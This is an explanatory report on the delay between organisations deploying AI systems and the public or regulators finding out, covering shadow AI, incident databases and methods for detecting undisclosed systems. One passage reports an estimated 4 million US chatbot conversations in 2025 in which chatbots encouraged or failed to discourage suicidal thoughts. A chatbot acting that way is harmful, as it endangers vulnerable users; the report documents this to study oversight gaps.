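# The delay between AI deployment and public or regulatory awareness

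## What counts as deployment, awareness and lag

The delay between AI deployment and public or regulatory awareness is the time from when an organisation starts using an AI system in its real operations to when people outside the organisation find out. It can last months or years. An insurer can use software to sort claims, or a shop can use it to set prices, but until outsiders notice, they cannot test the system, complain about it or regulate it.

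The delay is the time between deployment and awareness, but both dates are vague. "Deployed" might mean a trial in two shops or a system running in every shop in the country. Awareness might begin when one engineer reads a job advertisement closely, or only when the system is on the evening news. Two careful people can look at the same case and calculate delays that differ by a year.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines two roles used throughout this report. The provider develops an AI system, or commissions it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of terms. One company can be both, and a person who uses a chatbot privately at home is not a deployer.

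### When a deployment starts

Organisations deploy most systems in steps. They may first run the software silently, producing scores that nobody acts on. They then run a pilot in one region or a couple of shops, where the scores begin to affect people. Full rollout may follow half a year later, or it may never happen.

Governments have not settled on which of these steps counts as the start. Officials face this question whenever they design a registry, a list in which organisations must or may enter the AI systems they use. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, collects such a list from federal agencies every year. The form in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had four date fields, for when the agency initiated the project, began to buy or build the system, implemented it and retired it. OMB's *Guidance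 on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) replaced them with a single field for the date when the use became operational "or the pilot's start date". An agency that piloted a tool for a year before rolling it out can enter either date, and readers of the list cannot tell which one it chose. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, put the 2025 federal list at about 3,600 uses, but that total includes tools still in development, pilots and retired systems.

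The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record once a tool within its scope reaches the pilot phase. The EU's AI Act sets a later threshold, since a temporary test on real people outside a laboratory does not count as "putting into service" if the company meets certain conditions. The Act still covers such a test, because its exemption for research and testing before market entry does not extend to real-world conditions, according to the copy of Article 2 in AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

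From here on, deployment means the use of an AI or automated system in real operations, including pilots that affect real customers or workers. It excludes silent running, in which a system runs but nobody acts on its output. Pilots count because they are when a system can first hurt somebody. The drawbacks are that this definition gives longer delays than counting from full rollout would, and that it treats a trial in two shops the same as a national system.

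### Who knows, and what they know

Even the deployer's own management may not know about a deployment, because employees sometimes use AI tools at work without their employer's approval or knowledge, a practice known as shadow AI. Outside the organisation, those who may find out include specialists (such as the supplier's other customers and people who attend trade conferences), journalists, regulators and the general public. These groups do not find out in a fixed order. A regulator can hear from a former employee long before any reporter does, and specialists can regard as common knowledge something that would astonish the deployer's customers. Saying that a deployment "was known" is therefore of little use without specifying who knew.

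Awareness can mean knowing that a system exists, what it does or what harm it causes, and these facts can come out years apart.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a deployment that was publicly reported but had no known case of the harm in question. They work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. The database had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors did not log an incident because they were waiting for a known case of the software misidentifying a Palestinian. They considered whether the system's existence already harmed people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination, which would have made it an incident at once. To handle such cases, they added a second category, the "issue", for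 an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

The public can also know that a tool exists without knowing how it functions. Under the British policy, a department may obscure or withhold particular fields of a tool's record, for instance to stop people gaming the tool, while still disclosing that it has the tool. It may keep the tool's existence secret only in rare cases.

People can also be harmed before they know that AI was involved. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim knows about the refusal but may not know that software played a part in it. A familiar product can also cause unfamiliar harm. Google Search was well known long before November 2024, when changes to its algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, according to an incident listed in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

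### Three lags on one timeline

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Some collections also include near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the AIAAIC Repository, a public database, which defines an incident as an event "that becomes public". This definition excludes harms that stay secret.

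With that in place, the three delays are:

- **Detection lag**: the time from the start of a deployment until a named outside group (researchers, press, regulator or public) knows of it.
- **Action lag**: the time from a regulator's or the public's awareness until the first formal measure, such as a complaint, fine or rule.
- **Reporting delay**: the time from the start of a harm until it enters an incident record.

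In an invented example, a home insurer buys software that flags claims as suspicious, and staff delay or refuse the claims it flags. Day 0 is the first day this happens to real customers.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2024 | −28 | The software scores live claims silently; staff do not see the scores |
| 4 March 2024 | 0 | Pilot in one region: staff begin to hold up flagged claims |
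| 10 June 2024 | 98 | The insurer refuses a valid claim for a leaking roof because of a false flag |
| 2 September 2024 | 182 | The insurer extends the software to the whole country |
| 15 January 2025 | 317 | The supplier posts conference slides that name the insurer as a customer |
| 10 February 2025 | 343 | A former employee tips off a regulator, which opens a confidential investigation |
| 20 May 2025 | 442 | A newspaper reveals the software and explains how it sorts claims |
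| 1 July 2025 | 484 | The owner of the leaking roof reads the article and contacts the reporter |
| 8 July 2025 | 491 | An incident database adds the refused claim |
| 17 November 2025 | 623 | The regulator files a complaint against the insurer |

The detection lag is 343 days for the regulator and 442 days for the press and public. Counting from national rollout would reduce the press figure from 442 days to 260. The action lag is 280 days from when the regulator knew, or 181 days from when the public did. The reporting delay is 393 days, from the refused claim on day 98 to the database entry on day 491. None of these measures can replace another. If the regulator had acted the morning after the newspaper story, for example, the public's detection lag would still have been 442 days.

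A reporting delay of 393 days is on the long side but not outlandish. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled three public databases and found that, where both dates were available, the record followed the start of the harm by a median of 117 days. The middle half of those cases ran from 5 days to 485. For 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, report a mean of 170 days. (A mean and a median are not directly comparable, since a few very late reports can drag a mean upwards.)

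The law can also count time from a different starting point. Under the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, "becomes aware" of it. A company that learns of a harm a year after it occurs and reports it ten days later has met this deadline.

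The rollout on day 182 also increases exposure, which is how much a system is used, for example miles driven or decisions made. Exposure is the denominator of an incident rate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Once the invented insurer goes national, the software scores far more claims, so the number of wrongful refusals will probably rise even if the software gets no worse.

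### Dating real cases

Real cases do not come with a table like that. For each one in the sections on retail, logistics and finance, five dates matter, as far as anyone has documented them:

1. **Earliest documented use** on real customers, workers or other people. Actual use may have begun earlier, so a lag counted from this date is usually a minimum. Where a company adds a new function to a system that people already know about, the clock starts when the new function goes live.
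2. **First public trace**, such as the supplier's slides above. A trace shows that an outsider could have found the system. It does not show that anyone did, so it does not end the detection lag.
3. **First press or research account**, which normally does end it, for the press and the public. The account may cover existence, function or harm, and it is worth noting which.
4. **First known regulator involvement**, for instance a letter, an inspection or a subpoena.
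5. **First formal action**: the complaint, fine or rule. A subpoena shows that a regulator is looking into something, and belongs under the previous date.

Lags worked out this way exist only for systems that somebody eventually found, which skews them.

Sources often give only a month or year when an exact day is needed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that even the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so "end" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They mention that having the filer mark each date as known, estimated or unknown could help.

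Allmendinger and colleagues use a different convention, and place a date known only to the month or year on its first day. That is reasonable for their purpose, but when applied to the start of a lag, it always gives the longest possible lag. If we knew only that the invented insurer began using the software "in 2024", the lag to the newspaper story would be between 140 and 505 days, and the convention would give 505. Knowing that it began "in March 2024" would narrow the range to between 415 and 445 days. It is more honest to give the range. The shortest lag runs from the latest possible start to the earliest possible end, and the longest runs from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end.

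The choice of date can change a finding as well as a number. Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before the harm began. When they used the date in the database instead of the start of the harm, 106 more incidents counted as forewarned, because warnings filed between the two dates were now included. Their main result held with either date.

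The date of regulator awareness is the hardest of the five to establish, because regulators mostly investigate in private. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, generally keeps the existence and targets of an investigation confidential until it issues or files a complaint, announces a settlement or closes the matter. The FTC (1998) set out that policy with narrow exceptions, such as when the target has already disclosed the investigation. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), still describe investigations as "generally nonpublic". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, uses nearly the same wording in its rule, eCFR's *Confidential treatment of demand material and non-public nature of investigations*.

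A complaint's date is therefore only the latest possible date of regulator awareness. In the insurer's case, someone who assumed the regulator found out on the day of the complaint, 17 November 2025, would calculate a detection lag of 623 days, when the true figure was 343, and an action lag of zero. The newspaper story gives a better estimate. The regulator presumably read it and so knew by 20 May at the latest, which makes its action lag at least 181 days.

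In a recent case, a regulator was ahead of the public. On 30 September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating the two AI developers, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas in an investigation begun over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). If "summer" means June to August, the investigation began 30 to 121 days before Walker reported it.

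## Why an AI system in use can go unnoticed

Outsiders learn of an AI system when someone who knows about it tells them or when they work it out from its effects. Both routes often fail. The deployer's managers may not know about the system, and if they do, they may have no duty to tell anyone and some good reasons not to. Customers see too little to tell that AI is in use, and people who notice that something has gone wrong may never connect it to AI.

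### When the firm itself does not know

A claims handler who pastes a customer's letter into a free chatbot and copies out its verdict is using an AI system to handle a real customer's case. Nobody else at the insurer knows that this happened or when it began. Using a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email hardly matters here.

Estimates of how many employees use AI without their employer's knowledge vary widely. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 25,000 UK workers, of whom 63% had used AI at work. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer "has banned or would disapprove of".

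Companies that sell AI or security software report far more. Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). In a survey apparently by the software vendor PagerDuty, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*). Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks data movements rather than asking people, found a third of employees using AI through personal accounts.

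Part of the gap comes from the wording, since a tool that nobody at the firm has ruled on is unapproved but not banned. But the two surveys still cannot both describe the same workforce, because Microsoft's 71% for unapproved AI is higher than Deloitte's 63% for any AI, and Microsoft published almost a year earlier. Deloitte's tenth looks like the better starting point for Britain, because its sample was large and its question narrow. Deloitte also sells advice on AI, but a low figure does little to help it sell that advice. The figure is probably an underestimate, because some people who hide their AI use from their boss will also hide it from a pollster. Even so, it would mean about 50 people in a firm of 500.

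The most quoted global figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Its sample included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that 44% of employees in the study admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Not every policy breach involves a banned tool, since a breach could include pasting customer data into an approved one. The fieldwork began in November 2024, so the data are old for a fast-changing field like AI. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use tools their organisation has not sanctioned.

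Employees seem to hide AI use mostly out of embarrassment. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* describes a poll of more than 1,500 British workers in which a third did not tell bosses or senior colleagues about their AI use, and about a quarter thought co-workers would question their ability if they did. Bosses hide it too. One data analyst interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) was surprised to discover that his boss used AI, because he had assumed the boss's reports came straight "from his head".

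In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found that people minded some kinds of concealment much more than others. When AI obscured how much effort, attention or doubt had gone into the work, 822 accounts described creating or allowing this and only 50 described resisting it. When AI obscured whose voice or reasoning a text contained, 464 described creating or allowing this and 344 described resisting it. An AI conducted the interviews and a language model sorted most of the answers, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Van Nuenen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which admitting to AI use lowered trust, so employees who are honest about using it may be trusted less.

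*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, found that 88% of 506 senior decision-makers at UK businesses were very or fairly confident that they had "a good understanding" of how their employees use AI. In a separate sample of 1,215 workers, 42% said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use AI. This suggests that many employers have not asked how their workers use it. It does not prove the employers wrong, because the two groups did not come from the same firms and workers without guidance are not necessarily hiding their use.

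Checking is also technically hard, as Canale and Soulis explain. An IT department's inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an employee's home-made script, which has no installer. A network monitor can detect an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and it misses AI models that run entirely on a laptop. Canale and Soulis built a detector for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out, and tested it on 12 artificial agents on one Windows computer. It detected each of them in most runs, but an agent that worked only intermittently was detected in about one scan in three. These checks don't cover personal phones. An employment lawyer told Claims Journal that employers do not necessarily have the evidence when staff use their own ChatGPT accounts on those phones.

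Suppliers can also bring AI into a firm by adding features to software it already uses or by passing its data to a subcontractor that runs AI. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports that DataGrail reviewed data protection documents from 2,400 business software providers and found that 63.6% failed to disclose AI subcontractors. DataGrail sells privacy software, so it profits from worry about this. It also looked only at providers that advertise their AI, so their customers presumably knew they were buying AI, but they did not know who else handled the data. The figure is therefore weak evidence about AI that arrives in software not sold as AI, which is the more worrying case here.

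The supplier may not know either. DataGrail's chief executive told LaCasse that suppliers quite likely do not know everything their own partners do with the data. A legal director at the recruitment company Randstad pointed out that a firm can become a deployer under the EU AI Act without realising it. A privacy lawyer said that firms which miss an AI subcontractor have often not done their checks properly. Some firms also only partly understand AI they bought knowingly, as UK financial firms have acknowledged.

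### Firms that know and say nothing

Most deployers do not have to report even the harm their AI systems cause. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws on AI-specific incident reporting only in the EU, California and New York, and New York's law does not take effect until 2027. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the general-purpose models that pose the largest risks, but authorities do not have to publish the reports. The two state laws require reports only from a handful of leading AI developers, and only about catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws would normally cover a supermarket's pricing software.

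Outsiders can learn much more about AI in use when companies are legally required to report on it. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported crashes that caused injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Some are duplicates, because several companies may report the same crash. Still, the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI but relies on people sending in reports, held only 1,460 incidents in total.

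When firms have no duty to disclose their use of AI, silence is often the sensible commercial choice. A pricing method is worth less once competitors can copy it, and a fraud check works less well once fraudsters know what triggers it. If a firm says publicly that software helps decide claims, a customer's lawyer also learns which documents to demand. Firms seldom explain in public why they kept quiet, so it is hard to say how much each motive matters.

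There is better evidence that a firm can lose goodwill by talking about AI. In the King's College London study, 48% of the British public said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI. Book publishing may be an example. Employees at three large US publishers told WIRED that their companies use AI for marketing and communications, while authors face scrutiny over AI-written books, according to IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026). The publishers may have avoided announcing this because it would be awkward, or they may not have thought marketing copy was worth an announcement.

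Some firms have good reason to publicise their use of AI. Almost two-thirds of the British employers told King's that investors, shareholders or senior leaders encourage them to use it. But a firm can tell investors about "AI-driven efficiency" without telling customers which decisions the software makes.

Much AI use goes unannounced without any intent to hide it. The employers most often used AI for data analysis (56%), research (41%) and administrative tasks such as note-taking and scheduling (40%), and nobody expects them to announce such routine uses. Uses that can affect outsiders more directly were less common, but 38% used AI in customer service and 31% in human resources or recruitment.

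Firms also disagree about what AI is. The Randstad director called it a "container term" for what may be hundreds of different systems, and the King's researchers let workers answer "I'm not sure what counts as AI". An insurer that has scored claims with the same statistical formula for fifteen years might honestly say it uses no AI, while a competitor describes a similar formula as AI in its brochure. A firm's failure to mention AI is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding anything.

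### One customer, one decision

Customers find it hard to detect an AI system from the prices or decisions they receive, because each customer sees only their own. A shopper who pays £4.20 for coffee does not know what the app offered the next shopper, and even if she finds out, a voucher or yesterday's sale might explain the difference.

AI use is even harder to notice when the system makes decisions. Suppose the home insurer from the earlier example refused 8% of claims before it bought its software and 12% afterwards, and that the software only adds refusals. Two-thirds of the customers it now refuses would have been refused anyway, and even a customer who knew all about the software could not tell whether she was one of them. Detecting the rise reliably would take roughly 900 claims from before the change and 900 from after it, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. The insurer has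 those records, but a customer has only the letter about her own claim. When an AI developer uses its own model inside the company, there may be no customer who receives a decision at all.

People who work alongside a system can miss it too. A large European survey asked workers whether they use AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) points out that such a question picks up only the AI that workers notice, not AI in background processes. Countries and industries where more workers reported using AI also tended to be those where more companies reported using it, with a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of country and industry, but both measures could still be too low.

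### Six filters between a harm and a public record

Even when someone notices a harm, it may never enter the public record. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which a case must pass. They do not estimate how many cases pass each filter. The shares below are invented, and apply to 10,000 wrongly refused insurance claims and, for comparison, 10,000 crashes of driverless taxis.

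| Filter | What has to happen | Refused claims: share passing | Claims left | Taxi crashes: share passing | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | 50% | 5,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of AI | 10% | 500 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 60% | 300 | 100% | 9,000 |
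| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 30 | 90% | 8,100 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 15 | 80% | 6,480 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | 80% | 12 | 100% | 6,480 |

Four of the six filters let through at least half of the refused claims that reach them, but only 12 of the 10,000 reach the database. Anyone who compared the two final counts would conclude that crashes were 540 times as common as wrongful refusals, although the example has equal numbers of each. The shares multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the final count. If twice as many customers suspected software, the database would hold 24 refusals instead of 12, even if the insurer's behaviour stayed the same.

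Incident databases can miss most cases of a harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025, a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They assumed that figures published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hold for other companies' chatbots, so the true number could easily be half or double that. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the year. Because some entries cover many cases, the 12 represented between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, which is under 3% of the estimate. Nearly all of those conversations came from two broad entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

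The public and regulators are most likely to notice harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, an example given by Mengesha and colleagues. Harms are also more likely to be noticed if the victim is an individual consumer who speaks English, has money and complains loudly, and if a regulator already watches the industry. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court are moderately likely to be noticed. Slow harms spread across many people rarely are, especially when they fall on poor or remote communities. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

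Which incidents the AI Incident Database records depends largely on a small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of them send in articles they happen to come across rather than searching for incidents, so they usually miss harms that no newspaper covers or that are reported only in a language few of them read.

The filters also affect one another, and a newspaper investigation can let more cases through several of them at once. Suppose a reporter reveals that the insurer uses the software. Customers recognise what happened to them, so attribution rises from 10% to 40%. They know whom to call, so disclosure also rises from 10% to 40%. The database's contributors read the coverage, so capture rises from 50% to 100%. The number of refused claims that reach the database rises from 12 to 384, although the insurer refuses no more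 claims than before.

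## How journalists and researchers find undisclosed systems

Journalists and researchers can rarely see inside a company, so they look for public traces of its AI systems. Prices may start to move in a new way or follow a rival's suspiciously closely, a text may be full of words that people seldom use, or a supplier may name its customers on its website. Any of these signs can mislead, and some companies advertise AI that they do not have.

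### Sudden changes in behaviour

Firms rarely reveal what software sets their prices. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason why nobody had measured the software's effect on prices. Researchers could get around this lack of disclosure in Germany, where a government unit collects detailed price data for every petrol station. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used those data to work out which stations had adopted pricing software.

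"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market" looked for signs of pricing software by measuring how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were on average, and how quickly the station changed its price after a rival changed its own. The choice of measures was based partly on the software suppliers' marketing, which promised fast and continuous reactions to the market.

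They then looked for a break in each measure using the Quandt likelihood ratio test. For every date in a long window, the test compares the station's behaviour before and after that date and calculates an F-statistic, which is larger when splitting the data there explains more of the variation. It then selects the date with the highest F-statistic. Suppose a station changed its price about five times a day until the end of May 2017 and about eight times a day from June. A split at 1 June would give the highest F-statistic. A split at 1 March would give a lower one, because it would group three months of days with about five changes with the later days that had about eight. Some date always has the highest F-statistic, even at a station where nothing changed, so the threshold for counting it as a break has to be higher than if the researchers had tested only one date.

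A single break might just mean the station had a new manager, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three measures broke within eight weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks fell in mid-2017. That fits a report in the December 2017 issue of *Tankstop*, a German trade magazine, that the Danish company a2i Systems had begun offering its AI pricing service to German stations. The match is reassuring but not fully independent evidence, because the team had centred its search window on the 2017 date, which Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, attribute to trade publications.

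The researchers next compared profit margins. Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because an energetic manager might both buy the software and raise profits in other ways. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's head office. Such a decision makes adoption more likely at every station but should not depend on who manages any one of them.

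On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 1.5 cents per litre, or 12%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 3.4 cents, nearly 30%, when both adopted, and did not change when only one did. The increase began only about a year after adoption. Assad and colleagues take this to mean that the programs gradually learned to collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement to do so.

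The 2020 paper was marked preliminary, but the pattern seems to have held up. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version, which found that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt algorithmic pricing. The final version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

The first version came out in July 2020, about three years after the estimated adoption date. If margins started to rise in mid-2018, drivers had been paying more for about two years by then. People in the industry could have known about the software much sooner, since *Tankstop* covered it within about six months. But that report described a product on sale and did not establish which stations used it or what happened to their margins.

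The test can also flag the wrong station. A manager who sets prices by hand may start changing them faster in response to a rival's software. Assad and colleagues found many two-station markets in which only one station showed the breaks, which suggests that this problem was not widespread. The test cannot distinguish AI from simpler automated rules, though either counts as deployment. It also misses any station that was already using the software when the data began, because that station's behaviour never changed.

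### Prices that follow other prices

A researcher without years of price history can look for sellers whose prices respond to competitors' prices the way a program would. Chen, Mislove and Wilson did this in 2014 and 2015 for *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, which studied the part of Amazon's site where independent sellers compete with one another and with Amazon. It was already known that some sellers there used automated pricing. Two sellers' programs, for example, had once accidentally raised the price of a used textbook to $23 million. But outsiders didn't know how many sellers used such programs, or which ones.

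To decide how often to collect prices, Chen and colleagues first checked five products every minute for three days. They found that 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these were probably not real, because Amazon can take up to 15 minutes to update a price across all its systems, and the old price sometimes reappears in the meantime. The researchers chose to check every 25 minutes and collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products, in one round from September to December 2014 and another in August and September 2015.

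For each seller and product, they compared the seller's price over time with the lowest price any other seller offered, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two series always rise and fall together. They counted a seller as algorithmic if the correlation was at least 0.7 and the seller had changed the price at least 20 times. They found 543 such sellers, or 2.4% of the total.

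The 20-change minimum reduces the number of sellers flagged by mistake. The percentages imply that the study covered roughly 22,600 sellers, so if coincidence had flagged one in a hundred, there would have been more than 200 mistakes. Only about 1,430 sellers changed any price 20 times or more, and the same error rate among them would produce at most 14 mistakes. But the rule misses sellers who use software and rarely change their prices. With a minimum of 10 changes, the number of flagged sellers rises from 543 to 918. Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers who really used pricing software, so they could not check which figure was closer to the true number.

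The study came out in April 2016, so by then the sellers it identified in the 2014 round had been using software for at least 16 months, and those in the 2015 round for at least six.

The method finds only software that copies or undercuts other prices. A program that raises a price because stock is running low would not pass the correlation test. The researchers also recorded only the public price, so they would not have noticed if a seller's software showed different prices to different people. Detecting that requires many shoppers to check the same item at the same moment, as in the coordinated test of the grocery app Instacart.

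### Words that people seldom use

A company that uses a chatbot to write its press releases leaves evidence in the text, since language models use some words much more often than people do. It is hard to judge a single document this way. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced a method that instead estimates the share of AI-modified text in a whole collection, on the grounds that AI-text detectors are unreliable.

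The method treats the collection as a mixture of text by people and text by AI:

P = (1−α)·P_human + α·P_AI

P is how often a word appears in the collection, and P_human and P_AI are how often it appears in human writing and AI writing, respectively. The unknown is α, the share of text that AI wrote or substantially changed.

Suppose a certain word appears in 2% of the sentences that people write in job adverts and in 12% of those that an AI writes. In a new batch of 1,000 sentences, it appears in 40, or 4%. If α is the share of sentences written by AI, then 4 = (1−α)·2 + α·12, which gives α = 20%. A second word appears in 10% of people's sentences and 5% of the AI's. It appears in 9.2% of the batch, which on its own would give α = 16%. The method combines the two counts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes them most probable together. If the counts are treated as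 independent, the result is 19.6%. This is close to 20% because the first word, which the AI uses six times as often as people do, is much more informative. With only two words and 1,000 sentences, the margin of error is still over 11 percentage points either way, so researchers use whole vocabularies and thousands of documents.

To get the human frequencies, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, used texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had a language model produce the AI versions. They then tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they knew, from 0% to 25%, and its error stayed below 3.3%. Their main estimates were these:

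| Type of text | Early estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1.5% (before ChatGPT) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% (before ChatGPT) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PR Newswire | 2–3% (before ChatGPT) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job adverts from firms that post few of them | 0–2% (before ChatGPT) | 5–10% (October 2023) |
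| Press releases from United Nations country teams | 3.1% (early 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

The figures from before ChatGPT are almost all false positives, so they show roughly how much error to expect in the later figures. Among firms that post few adverts, the share reached 14.1% for those founded after 2015, compared with 4.0% for those founded before 1980. The share was only 3 to 4% in the full set of LinkedIn adverts, which large firms dominate.

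The complaints should be considered separately because consumers write most of them, and private users are not deployers. The press releases and job adverts are better evidence of AI use inside organisations, although they show only that somebody used a writing tool.

The estimates for press releases and complaints jumped in early 2023, three to six months after ChatGPT appeared. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers the same collections of text, is dated June 2025, more than two years after the jump. The method can produce estimates sooner. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) came out in October 2026 and estimated that about one in four web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI-generated text.

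Liang and colleagues saw the growth of AI text slow sharply after 2023 and could not tell whether people had stopped adopting AI or the text had become harder to spot. The newer study found that growth on the web sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. Web pages differ from press releases, but it would be unwise to assume that AI use in company writing stayed at its 2024 level.

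The estimates can be wrong if human writing changes. In the example above, suppose people writing job adverts had themselves picked up the telltale word since 2021 and now used it in 3% of sentences instead of 2%. The true α would then be 11%, not 20%. Differences between groups of writers also skew the estimates. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this in academic papers by estimating α for each country and field twice, once with a common human baseline and once with the group's own. It also estimates α for papers from 2021, when hardly anyone could have used such tools, so any sizeable α must be an error.

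AI text that a person has heavily edited also goes uncounted, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their figures as a lower bound. *JAMA Network Open* allows a rare check because it requires authors to disclose AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector over the journal's articles. The detector flagged 11.2% of articles as of March 2025, but only 40% of those whose authors said they had used a language model. If it catches 40% of AI-assisted articles and wrongly flags up to 2.2% of the rest, as it did in some months before such tools were popular, the true share would be between 24% and 28%. That may be too high, because some authors who disclosed AI use may have used it only to polish a few sentences.

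False alarms matter more where AI use is rare. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found AI text in 105 of 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024, about 0.3%. If the detector wrongly flagged one human report in a thousand, about 33 of the 105 would be mistakes. The researchers chose Pangram, a commercial detector, because it rarely makes this error, and accepted that it would miss some AI-assisted reports.

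Researchers have also used these tools to study parliaments. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older texts from the British and Swedish parliaments and AI-written versions of them. They found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram, an AI-text detector whose maker helped fund the study, to check 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. Pangram flagged almost nothing in 2021. By 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text from the American sources and 7% from the Chinese ones, and the rise was statistically significant in four of the ten. The 2026 figure was 13% at China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, and 10%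 in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. The federal list of AI uses leaves out the Department of Defense, so the Army figure is a hint about AI use there, but essays in an Army journal reveal little about what the Army uses in operations. The study found no sign of AI writing from the White House science office, but its 2026 sample from that office was only five documents.

### Documents and insiders

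Statistics can show that something changed without showing who supplied the software or what it does. To find that out, reporters and researchers usually need documents or someone who has seen the system.

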